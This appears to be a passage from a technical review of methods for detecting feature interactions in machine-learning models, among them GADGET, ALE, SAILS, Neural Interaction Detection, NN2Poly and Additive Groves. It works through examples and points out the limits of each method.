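The curves do not show which other feature is involved in the interaction. Two rows usually differ in many features, and any of these could explain why their curves diverge. Goldstein and colleagues therefore colour the curves by a feature that the analyst suspects. They did this for a model fitted to 156 patients treated for depression with either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average the model predicted no difference between the treatments, but for individual patients the predicted difference ranged from −3 to +3 points on a standard depression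 scale. Colouring by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. With many candidate features, the analyst has to inspect a plot for each one, and a feature that interacts only in combination with a third may not produce a clear pattern in any of the plots.

### Splitting the rows to find the partner

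Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, automate this search. Their method, GADGET, divides the data rows into groups within which the curves are as similar as possible. The features that produce the best divisions are the partners. One step works as follows:

1. Compute the ICE curves for each feature of interest, and subtract from each curve its own mean. This removes everything in the prediction that does not involve the feature.
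2. At each grid value, add up the squared distances between the curves and their average. The total over the grid is the heterogeneity.
3. For each candidate feature and each possible threshold, divide the rows into those below and those above it, and compute the heterogeneity again within the two groups.
4. Keep the split with the lowest total, and repeat the procedure inside each group until further splits bring too little improvement.

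This is how a regression tree grows, except that the outcome is a whole curve instead of a number. The function x₁x₂, which scored zero on the spread measure, shows how the two methods differ. With four rows that contain every combination of −1 and 1 for x₂ and an irrelevant feature x₃, two of the curves for x₁ rise from −1 to 1 and two fall from 1 to −1, so their average is flat. Each curve is 1 away from the average at both grid values, so the heterogeneity is 8. Splitting on x₃ leaves one rising and one falling curve in each group, and the total stays at 8. Splitting on x₂ groups identical curves together and reduces the total to 0.

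Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits reduce the heterogeneity to zero, provided that the candidates include every partner. But the algorithm evaluates only one split at a time. If the model is x₁x₂x₃ and the features are balanced, splitting on either x₂ or x₃ alone leaves both rising and falling curves for x₁ in each group. Neither split reduces the heterogeneity, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing x₂ or x₃ as a partner of x₁, although splitting on both in turn would fully separate the rising curves from the falling ones.

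GADGET did well when a first split brought an immediate gain. In one simulation, x₁ had a slope of 3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. For a neural network trained on 500 rows, GADGET split once, at x₃ = −0.003, and removed 99% of the heterogeneity of all three features. In a harder simulation, the slope of x₁ depended on x₃, then on x₄ on one side of the first split and x₅ on the other, and in one branch also on x₂. GADGET split first on x₃ in all 30 runs. With an XGBoost model, the second level of splits was correct in 90% of the runs. With a random forest, it was correct in 63% of the runs for one branch and 73% for the other, possibly because the forest had learned somewhat different effects.

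The framework can also use other measures of a feature's effect, such as the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the features and splits each interaction's effect equally among its members. Each member's share shrinks as the interaction's order grows, and this version reached the second level in only 10% of the XGBoost runs. Recomputing the Shapley values inside each group raised that to 87%, because splitting on a feature fixes it and so lowers the order of the remaining interactions.

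Another option is accumulated local effects (ALE), which measure only small changes around each row's actual values. This matters when features are correlated, because an ICE curve runs through combinations that the model never saw in training. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the three-feature simulation with increasing correlation between x₁ and x₃. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version split on x₃ first. At 0.9, the ICE version did so for only 70% of the neural networks and chose x₁ for the rest, while the ALE version was always correct. The networks' error on new data was no higher at 0.9 than at lower correlations, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

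A split on a feature does not prove that the feature interacts. In one simulation, x₁ and x₂ interacted and x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂. When GADGET could use all the features, it also split on x₃, and sometimes on a fourth feature that had no effect at all. Herbinger and colleagues recommend first screening the features with a permutation test, which limited the splits in this simulation to x₁ and x₂.

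They also applied the ALE version to a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Splitting the data into working days and other days removed 88% of the heterogeneity in the effects of the hour and the type of day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and followed nearly the opposite pattern on other days. When they also allowed splits on temperature, a second split reduced the heterogeneity in the hour's effect by another 15% but barely changed the heterogeneity in temperature's effect. They call such interactions asymmetric. However, the contrast defined in the first section is symmetric in the two features, and the asymmetry comes from the split. Grouping rows by temperature makes the hour curves more alike, but the temperature curves can still differ from one hour to the next.

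### Second-order accumulated local effects

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced ALE. For a single feature, ALE divides the feature's range into intervals and moves each row only from one end of its own interval to the other. It averages the resulting changes in the model's prediction within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right to form the curve.

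The version for pairs applies the four-cell contrast to small rectangles. It divides both ranges into K intervals, which gives K² cells. For each row in a cell with corners a and b for x₁ and c and d for x₂, it computes

[f(b, d) − f(a, d)] − [f(b, c) − f(a, c)],

with the row's other features unchanged. It then averages this difference over the rows in the cell. The accumulated surface at any grid point is the sum of the averages in all the cells below and to the left of it.

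That surface is zero along its left and lower edges, because the sum starts there, and it therefore contains main effects that depend on where the grid begins. Apley removes them by computing the single-feature ALE curves of the surface itself and subtracting them, followed by the mean. For f = x₁x₂ on a grid with the points 0, 1 and 2, the difference is 1 in each of the four cells. If all cells hold equally many rows, the calculation is:

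| Upper corner of cell (x₁, x₂) | Accumulated sum | Main effects | Remainder | Minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 + 1.5 | −2 | +0.25 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 3 + 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1.5 + 3 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3 + 3 | −2 | +0.25 |

The last column has the same checkerboard pattern as the remainder of the claims table. For an additive function, the difference would be zero in every cell and the surface would be flat.

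The main effects that Apley subtracts depend on how the features are distributed. For f = x₁x₂ with standard normal features whose correlation is ρ, the ALE surface is x₁x₂ − ρ(x₁² + x₂² − 1), whereas partial dependence gives x₁x₂. The two differ only by functions of single features, so they contain the same interaction. But a score computed from the ALE surface depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the mean square of the surface is 0.5, half its value for independent features, although the model is the same.

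The surface excludes main effects, so its slope is not a feature's whole effect. Apley fitted boosted trees to census data on 30,162 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Between 35 and 80 working hours a week, the surface for age and hours rose by 0.3 in log-odds for 25-year-olds and fell by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. Adding the main effect of hours turns that fall into a rise of about 0.6, so longer hours still raised the prediction for 75-year-olds.

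ALE also takes much less computation than partial dependence. An ALE surface needs four predictions per row however fine the grid, while a partial dependence surface needs K² per row on a K-by-K grid. On the census data, the ALE surface took 15 seconds on a 50-by-50 grid, and the partial dependence surface took 35 minutes on a 20-by-20 grid.

A drawback of staying close to the data is that some cells contain no rows. If two features are almost equal, nearly all rows lie along the diagonal, and a 50-by-50 grid may have little more than 50 occupied cells out of 2,500. An empty cell has no average difference, and Apley's plots mark it with a black rectangle. The accumulated sum still includes that cell, so the value the software fills in affects every grid point above and to the right. In the small example, suppose that no row has a low x₁ and a high x₂. Filling that cell with zero would lower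 the accumulated sum at (1, 2) from 2 to 1 and at (2, 2) from 4 to 3. The difference within each occupied cell stays correct, but comparisons across the empty cell depend on the filled-in value.

Averaging within cells can also cancel an interaction, as averaging does in partial dependence. If the model is x₁x₂x₃ and x₃ is −1 and 1 equally often in every cell, the ALE surface for x₁ and x₂ is flat.

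### SAILS: explaining the local effects with a second model

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same small changes but does not average them. For a chosen feature x₁, it divides each row's change in prediction by the width of the row's interval to get a local slope. For the model x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, this slope is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Among rows with nearly the same x₁, the slope varies only because of x₂, the feature that interacts with x₁.

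In each interval, SAILS fits a simple surrogate model to the local slopes. The surrogate is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one smooth curve for each of the other features. If x₁ does not interact with a feature in that interval, that feature's curve should be flat. Since every feature has its own curve, SAILS can identify the features that interact with x₁ without searching over splits.

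SAILS decides which curves are not flat with an F-test, a standard test of whether a group of coefficients are all zero. This gives one p-value per feature and interval. SAILS then combines each feature's p-values across the intervals by taking their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. With 19 intervals, for example, one p-value of 0.001 and eighteen of 0.5 combine to 0.018, so an interaction confined to a small part of the range can still be detected. After correcting for the number of features tested, SAILS flags every feature whose combined value is below 0.05.

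The F-test assumes that the slopes contain independent random errors, but the slopes come straight from the model's predictions and contain none. The threshold therefore does not mean that 5% of non-interacting features will be flagged, which is why Heiß and colleagues call the rule a heuristic.

They tested it with x₁ as the chosen feature, five features that interact with it (x₂ to x₆), and three that have no effect (x₇ to x₉). Each of the 30 runs per setting used 1,000 rows. The main results come from applying SAILS to the true function instead of a trained model, so that the correct answer was known:

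| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Independent features, only pairwise interactions | Low values for all five partners, very few false positives |
| Correlated features: x₁ has a correlation of about 0.85 with x₄ and with x₇ | Detection still reliable; x₇ correctly counted as non-interacting |
| Independent features, with x₁x₂x₃ added | Errors still low |
| Independent features, with two more complex higher-order terms added | Weaker evidence for x₅, slightly more false positives |

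Heiß and colleagues describe the error rates as acceptably low in all four settings but show them only as boxplots, without giving the numbers. The result for correlated features is also weaker evidence than it seems. The true function doesn't contain x₇, so the local slopes cannot depend on it, however strongly it is correlated with x₁. A model trained on such data might have learned a false interaction between the two, but this could not happen in the test because it used the true function instead of a trained model.

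Correlation did affect the second task of SAILS, describing the form of an interaction. If the effect of x₁ is a straight line whose slope depends on the partner, the partner's curve is the same in every interval. If the interaction is a product of two single-feature functions, the curve keeps its shape across intervals and changes only in scale. SAILS measures how well each description fits. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, these measures separated the types perfectly. Correlation modestly weakened the first measure, and SAILS could not compute the second for x₄ because the intervals shared no value of x₄ to use as a reference point.

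None of the settings contains a higher-order interaction on its own, because every feature in the added terms also has a pairwise interaction with x₁, which SAILS can detect. For f = x₁x₂x₃ with balanced, independent features, the local slope of x₁ is x₂x₃, which no sum of a curve in x₂ and a curve in x₃ can approximate, so the surrogate should find nothing. Heiß and colleagues suggest checking how well the surrogates fit, since a poor fit would point to higher-order interactions. In their simulations, however, each surrogate had eight curves with seven coefficients each, fitted to only about 53 rows per interval. With roughly as many coefficients as rows, a near-perfect fit was almost guaranteed, and the average share of variation explained was 1.000 even in the most complex setting.

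On trained models, the rule tends to flag too many features to be selective. For a support vector machine, a model that predicts from similarity to its training rows, SAILS often flagged every feature. For an XGBoost model of electricity consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, it flagged all six features tested as partners of solar radiation, with values below 10⁻⁹. The flagged interactions may well exist in the models, because a test on slopes without noise can detect very weak interactions.

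## Reading interactions from neural network weights

The detectors described so far treat a model as a function to query. Most of them average predictions over data rows, which can cancel an interaction. With a neural network, an analyst can look at the weights instead. Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores sets of features from the trained weights with some matrix multiplication and sorting, and needs no data or predictions.

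### Shared hidden units

NID applies to feedforward networks. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result, z, through a nonlinear function, usually max(0, z). The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.

Features can interact in this network only if they all feed into a common hidden unit. If no hidden unit depends on both x₁ and x₂, then each unit in the last hidden layer depends on at most one of them. The output adds up these units, so it is the sum of a function without x₁ and a function without x₂, which means the pair does not interact. The same argument works for larger sets of features.

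Requiring interacting features to share a hidden unit rules out almost nothing in practice, because nearly every weight in a trained network is nonzero, so each feature feeds into nearly every unit of the first hidden layer. NID therefore measures how strongly the features connect to a shared unit and how strongly that unit connects to the output.

### The score

A first-layer unit's influence is calculated by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then adding the products. For example, if a unit feeds two second-layer units with weights 0.5 and −0.2, and those units have output weights 0.6 and 1, the first unit's influence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. If the activation function never has a slope steeper than 1, the influence is an upper limit on how much the output can change when the unit's value changes by 1.

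The score of a set of features at that unit is

influence × smallest absolute input weight in the set,

and the total score is the sum over all first-layer units. If the unit's input weights for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 3, 2 and 0.1, the scores are:

| Set | Smallest weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| all three | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If the score used the average weight instead of the smallest, x₁ and x₃ would score 0.775, although the unit hardly responds to x₃. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average, from the maximum to the minimum, and the minimum recovered the most true interactions before the first false one. They also approximated a single unit without a bias, max(0, α₁x₁ + α₂x₂), with the quadratic that fits it best when the features are between −1 and 1. The quadratic's coefficient of x₁x₂ is always between 0.6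 and 0.75 times the smaller absolute weight, so the minimum is a good measure of the interaction in such a unit.

The score also depends on the units of measurement. If x₁ changes from centimetres to millimetres, its values become ten times larger, and a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as the old weight of 3. The score of x₁ and x₂ then falls from 1 to 0.15, although the predictions are the same. Scores are comparable only if the features were on a common scale during training.

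### From scores to a list of interactions

Scoring every pair is quick, but 30 features form more than a billion sets of two or more. NID uses a greedy search to avoid scoring them all. At each first-layer unit, it sorts the features by absolute weight and scores only the top two, the top three, and so on. For the unit in the example, it gives {1, 2} a score of 1 and {1, 2, 3} a score of 0.05, but does not score {1, 3}. With 30 features and 140 first-layer units, the search yields at most 4,060 candidate sets.

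At any one unit, a triple cannot score higher than the pairs it contains, but its total score across units can be higher than theirs. If three units give x₁, x₂ and x₃ nearly equal weights in different orders, each unit may add to the score of a different pair, while all three add to the score of the triple. When a set ranks above its own subsets, NID can drop the subsets, because the larger interaction implies the smaller ones.

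This way of adding up scores also causes errors when pairs overlap. As shown earlier, x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ has no three-way interaction. Tsang and colleagues report that NID often ranks the pairs in such functions perfectly when it scores only pairs, but that the greedy search often reports a single larger interaction instead. They could not say whether the search merges separate pairs or the network has learned a three-way interaction. For a given network, the eight-prediction contrast from the first section would distinguish the two explanations.

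The search can also miss interactions because the sets it finds tend to be nested inside one another. In a test with 200 features, the outcome depended on products of two to five features whose sets were not nested. NID recovered between 19% and 30% of the interactions of each order. A competing method called Shooter recovered at least 96%, but it had the advantage of assuming that interactions are products.

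Tsang and colleagues also adapt training to make the weights easier to interpret. They add a sparsity penalty, a multiple of the sum of absolute weights, to the training loss, which pushes weights that contribute little towards zero. An optional extension gives each feature its own small network and adds the outputs of these networks to the main network's output. The penalty applies only to the main network, so training tends to move main effects into the single-feature networks. Without this extension, the main network may represent main effects with units that several features share, which NID would wrongly detect as interactions.

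To decide how many interactions to keep, NID trains a second model, a sum of small networks with one for each feature and one for each interaction accepted so far. NID adds interactions from the top of the ranking until the model's performance on validation data stops improving. In their experiments, Tsang and colleagues stopped when this model matched the original network.

For California house prices, two interactions were typically enough, and the first was between longitude and latitude. A bicycle rental model with 12 features needed 12 interactions, with an average of 4.7 features each. In a task that separated the letters A–M from N–Z using 16 features of their shapes, NID selected one interaction containing all 16. This result is weak evidence of a 16-way interaction, because a term with access to every feature is an unrestricted network and could match the original even if no such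 interaction existed. The cutoff shows that the selected terms are enough for good predictions, but not that each is a real interaction.

### The ten-function experiment

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten functions, labelled F1 to F10, each with ten features. The functions include both pairwise and larger interactions. They generated 30,000 rows per function and used a third for training. The main network had four hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

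The comparison included two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), the H-statistic computed on RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's model, and Additive Groves, the tree-based method of Sorokina and colleagues. The averages cover all ten functions:

| Function | ANOVA | H-statistic (RuleFit) | Additive Groves | NID, main network only | NID, with single-feature networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
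| F4 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F5 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| F6 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At the time, this was a strong result for a method that ran orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves. But NID's lead over Additive Groves came almost entirely from functions F5 and F6. On the other eight, Additive Groves averaged 0.93, while NID averaged 0.91 without the single-feature networks and 0.93 with them.

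F5 shows the advantage of not averaging over rows. It contains the term x₈x₉x₁₀, and the H-statistic cannot detect the pairs in this term because each feature averages zero. NID ranked every interacting pair in F5 above every non-interacting pair.

The single-feature networks helped with F2 and F4, where the main network had modelled main effects as interactions. On F6 they reduced the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. This function contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), a three-way interaction. If one of the features is close to −1 or 1, the root is approximately

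constant + ½x₈² + ½x₉² + ½x₁₀²,

which has no interaction at all. Tsang and colleagues plotted the three single-feature networks and found these parabolas. The approximation is poor near the centre, where the root is 0 and the parabolas give about 0.5, but only about 1.4% of the rows lie within a distance of 0.3 from it. NID gave the three pairs low scores because the main network had little left to learn about them. The target function contains the interaction, but most of it was missing from the fitted model.

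Some of the pairs labelled as true are also extremely weak. In F7, ten of them come from the single term 1/(1 + (x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)²), in which the squared product averages only 0.004. Gao and Sun later measured the strength of all 104 labelled pairs in the ten functions, using features between 0 and 1. Forty pairs had a strength below 2% of their function's standard deviation, and two of these did not interact at all. For example, the term |x₆ + x₇| in F5 equals x₆ + x₇ when neither feature can be negative, and a plain sum has no interaction. A low AUC on these functions can therefore mean that a detector missed interactions too weak to matter.

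A high AUC can also be misleading when there are many pairs. Tsang and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 rows with 1,000 features. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, 950 interacted. NID's AUC was 0.984, which means it ranked an average of about 8,000 non-interacting pairs above each interacting pair, although a few very weak interactions could account for much of that average.

In an independent test, *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data* (Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on simulated antibody sequences with about 215 yes-or-no features. NID was several orders of magnitude faster than the others, but random forests and logic regression, which combines features with AND and OR, performed best for interactions of three or more features. Minotto and colleagues point out that NID takes only one candidate set of each size from each first-layer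 unit, so it can miss interactions if that layer has too few units.

### When large weights don't mean an interaction

Interacting features must share a hidden unit. NID relies on the reverse, that features with strong connections to a shared unit interact, and this is not always true. Consider a network with two hidden units:

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the second unit is zero and the first gives x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative, the first unit is zero and subtracting the second also gives x₁ + x₂. The network is therefore additive everywhere. But each unit has absolute input weights of 1 and an influence of 1, so NID gives the pair a score of 1 + 1 = 2.

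Changing the minus sign between the units to a plus turns the function into |x₁ + x₂|. When both features move between −1 and 1, the four cells are now 2, 0, 0 and 2, and the contrast is 4. NID's score is still 2, because the absolute weights are the same. No score based only on absolute weights can distinguish these two networks, although one has a strong interaction and the other has none.

Tsang and colleagues argue that random differences between trained weights make exact cancellation very unlikely. But approximate cancellation is enough to make the score misleading. If the second unit's output weight is −0.95 instead of −1, the contrast is only 0.1, while the pair's score is 1.95.

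Even a single unit can produce a false score, because NID ignores biases. If both features lie between −1 and 1, then max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 5) always equals x₁ + x₂ + 5, which is additive, but the pair scores 1. The sparsity penalty can encourage this arrangement because, leaving the bias aside, carrying x₁ + x₂ through one shared unit takes three weights of 1 (two into the unit and one out), while using a separate unit for each feature takes four. This is one reason to provide single-feature networks that the penalty does not affect.

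Taking absolute values also ignores cancellation between paths in the higher layers. In the earlier example of a unit's influence, the two paths contribute 0.3 and −0.2. If both second-layer units are active, a change in the first-layer unit affects the output at a rate of 0.1, but summing the absolute values gives 0.5.

Scoring only the first layer causes the opposite error, a missed interaction. Suppose one first-layer unit computes max(0, x₁), another computes max(0, x₂), and a second-layer unit adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. For features that are 0 or 1, the output is 1 if both are 1 and otherwise 0, so the contrast is 1. Neither first-layer unit receives both features, so NID's score for the pair is zero. Tsang and colleagues justified using only the first layer by its speed and good results in their experiments, and left shared units in later layers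 to future work.

NID is therefore better for proposing candidate interactions than for confirming them. In Gao and Sun's 2026 comparison, it ranked feature pairs much less accurately than interaction energy computed from the same networks' predictions.

### Later methods based on weights

*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces Persistence Interaction Detection, which uses connections throughout the network. The method starts with no connections and restores them one at a time, largest absolute weight first. At each first-layer unit, a set of features appears when connections link all of them through the unit to the output, and it disappears when another feature joins. Sets that last over a wider range of weights score higher.

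Liu and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights can change the score of a detected set only slightly. On the ten functions, their method reached an average AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.951 for NID on the same networks. That difference is much smaller than the one between NID's 0.951 and the 0.92 that Tsang and colleagues had reported for it with the same functions and layer sizes. Both methods were sensitive to regularisation strength. Like NID, Persistence Interaction Detection uses absolute weights, so it cannot distinguish x₁ + x₂ from |x₁ + x₂| in the two-unit example.

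*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) keeps the signs of the weights. It replaces the nonlinear function in each layer with a Taylor polynomial and combines the results using the weights, until the whole network becomes one polynomial in the original features. The coefficient of x₁x₂ then describes how the two features interact. This method handles cancellation between units. For example, the two-unit network still equals x₁ + x₂ exactly when max(0, z) is replaced with its smooth version, log(1 + eᶻ). The Taylor polynomial of log(1 + eᶻ) contains z²/8, so the first unit contributes x₁x₂/4 and the second −x₁x₂/4, which add up to zero.

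In one simulation, Morala and colleagues trained ten networks on data from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus noise, and the two largest average coefficients belonged to the two true terms. The method has no valid expansion for max(0, z) because that function has a corner at zero. Even with a smooth function, the approximation is accurate only near zero, so Morala and colleagues constrain the absolute weights entering each hidden unit to add up to 1, which can make training slower and less effective. The polynomial can also become large, with 23,426 coefficients for 50 features and terms up to order three. The R package *nn2poly* (2024) implements the method for fully connected networks.

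Changing the network's architecture can make the approximation unnecessary. In a bilinear layer, each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows that the weights of such a layer give its pairwise interactions exactly. If the two sums have weights w and v, the unit's coefficient for x₁x₂ is w₁v₂ + w₂v₁. Opposite coefficients cancel when units are added. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² have coefficients of 2 and −2, so their sum, 2x₁² + 2x₂², has no interaction.

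Language models with bilinear layers performed as well as standard ones for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same amount of data. But the calculation is exact only for the inputs of a single layer. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues analyse one layer at a time and find interactions between internal features rather than between the model's original inputs. They extract these features from the network's activity on a dataset. In one layer of a small language model, they found that a feature for negation, such as "not", interacts with features for negative sentiment to make positive words more likely.

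*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) derives an interaction score for features found by a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's internal activity. The score combines the model's weights with how strongly each feature is active at each token, so unlike NID it needs data.

Another approach replaces the network with a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its weights, and estimates interactions from averaged second derivatives. According to a 2021 survey by Tsang and colleagues, the paper that proposed this approach showed that detection quality is directly linked to the network's accuracy, which NID only assumes.

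NID suits fully connected networks with one input per feature, which are common for tabular data. In a convolutional network, the same weights apply at every position in an image, so they do not belong to particular pixels. In a transformer, the attention layers use the input to compute the strength of connections, so fixed weights cannot show which words will interact. Liu and colleagues extended their method to convolutional networks, but the extension analyses one image at a time.

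A network's weights may not show which input features interact, even when its units multiply internal features, because each internal feature may depend on many input features. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) studies such networks and measures interactions between the original input features with the four-cell contrast of the whole model's predictions. It averages the contrast's absolute value over many inputs so that positive and negative interactions do not cancel.

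## Finding interactions in tree ensembles

A decision tree's structure can be inspected as directly as a neural network's weights. Each prediction follows one path of yes-or-no splits from the root to a leaf, and the leaf's value applies only to rows that meet every condition on that path. If no path in any tree splits on both x₁ and x₂, each leaf's contribution depends on at most one of them. The ensemble's output is the sum of these contributions, so the two features do not interact.

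Two features must therefore share a path to interact, just as they must share a hidden unit in a network, but sharing a path does not guarantee an interaction. For example, a tree can split on x₁ at the root and then on x₂ on both sides, with the same effect each time. Every path then contains both features, but the tree is additive.

### The three-leaf tree

Trees can also contain interactions that the target function lacks. Gao and Sun give an example in which the target function is ax₁ + bx₂ and each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The tree splits on x₁ first, and then on x₂ only where x₁ = 1, which gives it three leaves. If a = 3 and b = 2, the values are:

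| | Target, x₂ = −1 | Target, x₂ = 1 | Tree, x₂ = −1 | Tree, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | −5 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Where x₁ = −1, the tree has a single leaf and predicts the average of −5 and −1. Its contrast is (5 − 1) − (−3 + 3) = 4, while the target's is zero. In general, the tree equals

ax₁ + (b/2)x₂ + (b/2)x₁x₂.

The last term comes from the tree's shape, not from noise, so more data will not remove it. Any tree of this shape trained on a new sample will also contain it.

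Averaging many trees can cancel the term. Some trees in a random forest may split on x₂ only where x₁ = −1, and those contain −(b/2)x₁x₂ instead. If both kinds of tree are equally common, the average is additive. If 70% of the trees contain +(b/2)x₁x₂ and 30% contain −(b/2)x₁x₂, 40% of the term remains.

In boosting, later trees can correct the first one, so the method does not depend on such luck. After the first tree in the example, the errors are zero where x₁ = 1, and −2 or 2 where x₁ = −1. If every later tree also has three leaves and the algorithm adds each one at full strength, the contrast falls from 4 to 2 after the second tree and to 1 after the third.

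In practice, weak false interactions remain even when the true function is additive. When Gao and Sun trained pairs of XGBoost models on separate data from additive functions, the false interactions that both models reproduced had a median strength of 0.08% of the spread of the predictions. For the true interactions in a similar test function, the median was 24%.

In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu turn every tree path into a rule, but warn that rules containing the same features can cancel each other out. They therefore look for interactions in the whole model's predictions. They also suggest favouring repeated splits on the same feature to reduce needless combinations. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) tried counting paths instead. They grew trees on the residuals of an additive model and looked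 for features that shared a path more often than their individual frequencies would predict. On synthetic problems, high counts matched the true interactions poorly.

### Additive Groves: forbidding one interaction at a time

Sorokina and colleagues test for an interaction between x₁ and x₂ without inspecting the trees. They train one ensemble without restrictions and another that cannot represent this interaction, then compare the two on test data. If the features interact in the target function, the restricted ensemble should predict worse.

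It is difficult to restrict a model without harming it in other ways. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both matter but do not interact. The obvious restriction on a single tree is to ban x₂ from any branch that has already split on x₁. If x₁ is the stronger feature, the tree will split on it at the root and can then never use x₂, so its error rises even though the features don't interact. Averaging many such trees doesn't help, because each one is fit to the whole function under the same restriction.

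Additive Groves solves this with sums of trees, called groves. The algorithm fits each tree in a grove to the error left by the others, retraining them in turn until the predictions settle. It starts with very small trees and gradually allows larger ones, which helps different trees fit different additive parts of the function. The final model averages 100 groves, each trained on a bootstrap sample (rows drawn at random with replacement).

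To forbid an interaction between x₁ and x₂, the algorithm grows two candidates for each tree, one without x₁ and one without x₂, and keeps the one that predicts better on the rows outside the bootstrap sample. Every tree then leaves out one of the two features, so the restricted ensemble meets the definition of having no interaction between them. Testing a set of k features takes k candidates per tree, so the computation for one test grows only linearly with k.

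The interaction score is

(test error of the restricted ensemble − test error of the free ensemble) / standard deviation of the outcome.

The score depends on real outcomes in the test data, so it reflects the target function as well as the model. For instance, the extra term in the three-leaf tree would not raise the score, because that term makes predictions worse. Sorokina and colleagues count a pair as interacting if the free ensemble's advantage exceeds three standard deviations of the free ensemble's error over ten runs. Those runs differed only in their random seeds, so the threshold does not account for variation between data samples.

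The test used a function with ten features and 11 interacting pairs, with 1,000 rows each for training, validation and testing. A preliminary selection step dropped one feature that was absent from the formula and another that had almost no influence. Of the remaining 28 pairs, five scored far above the threshold and a sixth just above it, and all six were real interactions. The method missed two weak interactions. It also identified the one three-way interaction among the pairs it had found, but not a four-way interaction that included the dropped low-influence feature.

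On a simulated robot arm with eight joints, six of the joint angles formed a single six-way interaction, and the other two did not interact with any feature. Establishing this required separate tests of all 20 triples, 15 sets of four and 6 sets of five among the six angles, and every test found an interaction. By contrast, data on computer processor activity had many pairwise interactions, all very small.

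The preliminary selection matters because a close copy of a feature can hide an interaction. If x₃ is nearly identical to x₂, a tree barred from using x₂ together with x₁ can use x₃ instead without increasing the error. Sorokina and colleagues therefore first remove every feature that the model doesn't need. Either of two near-identical features may remain, depending on the order in which they try the features.

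The main drawback is speed, because every pair of features needs its own ensemble. A single run on 10,000 rows from the same ten-feature function took Lou and colleagues almost a week.

### FAST: four quadrants of residuals

Lou and colleagues replaced the restricted ensembles with a much cruder test, FAST, which took about ten seconds on the same data. It works as follows:

1. Fit an additive model with one function per feature, and compute its residuals.
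2. For a pair of features, place one cut on each, which divides the rows into four quadrants.
3. Predict the mean residual in each quadrant, and record how much this reduces the sum of squared residuals.
4. Repeat for all possible cuts, and use the largest reduction as the pair's score.

To calculate the reduction, we square the sum of the residuals in each quadrant, divide by the number of rows in that quadrant, and add the four results. In the claims table from the first section, with 100 rows in each cell, an additive fit leaves residuals of +10, −10, −10 and +10. The quadrant sums are 1,000 or −1,000, so the reduction is 4 × 1,000²/100 = 40,000, which is all of the remaining variation.

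FAST is quick because it needs only one pass through the data per pair of features. It groups each feature's values into bins (eight in most of the experiments) and stores cumulative row counts and sums of residuals. It can then use those totals to score any of the 7 × 7 possible pairs of cuts without rereading the data.

FAST's accuracy depends heavily on the number of rows. With ten features and a million rows, it usually ranked every interacting pair of a random function above every other pair. With 100 features (4,950 pairs), it needed at least a million rows to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On the function that took Additive Groves a week, FAST put ten of the 11 true pairs at the top. The eleventh was so weak that a false pair ranked above it. Additive Groves ranked all 11 correctly.

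Like partial dependence, FAST misses the pairs in x₁x₂x₃ when the features are balanced, because each quadrant averages over the other features. A quadrant's mean can also include parts of a main effect that the additive model failed to fit. In Gao and Sun's tests, 83% of the false pairs FAST selected contained one feature with a main effect, and the pair term helped to fit that effect's leftover curvature.

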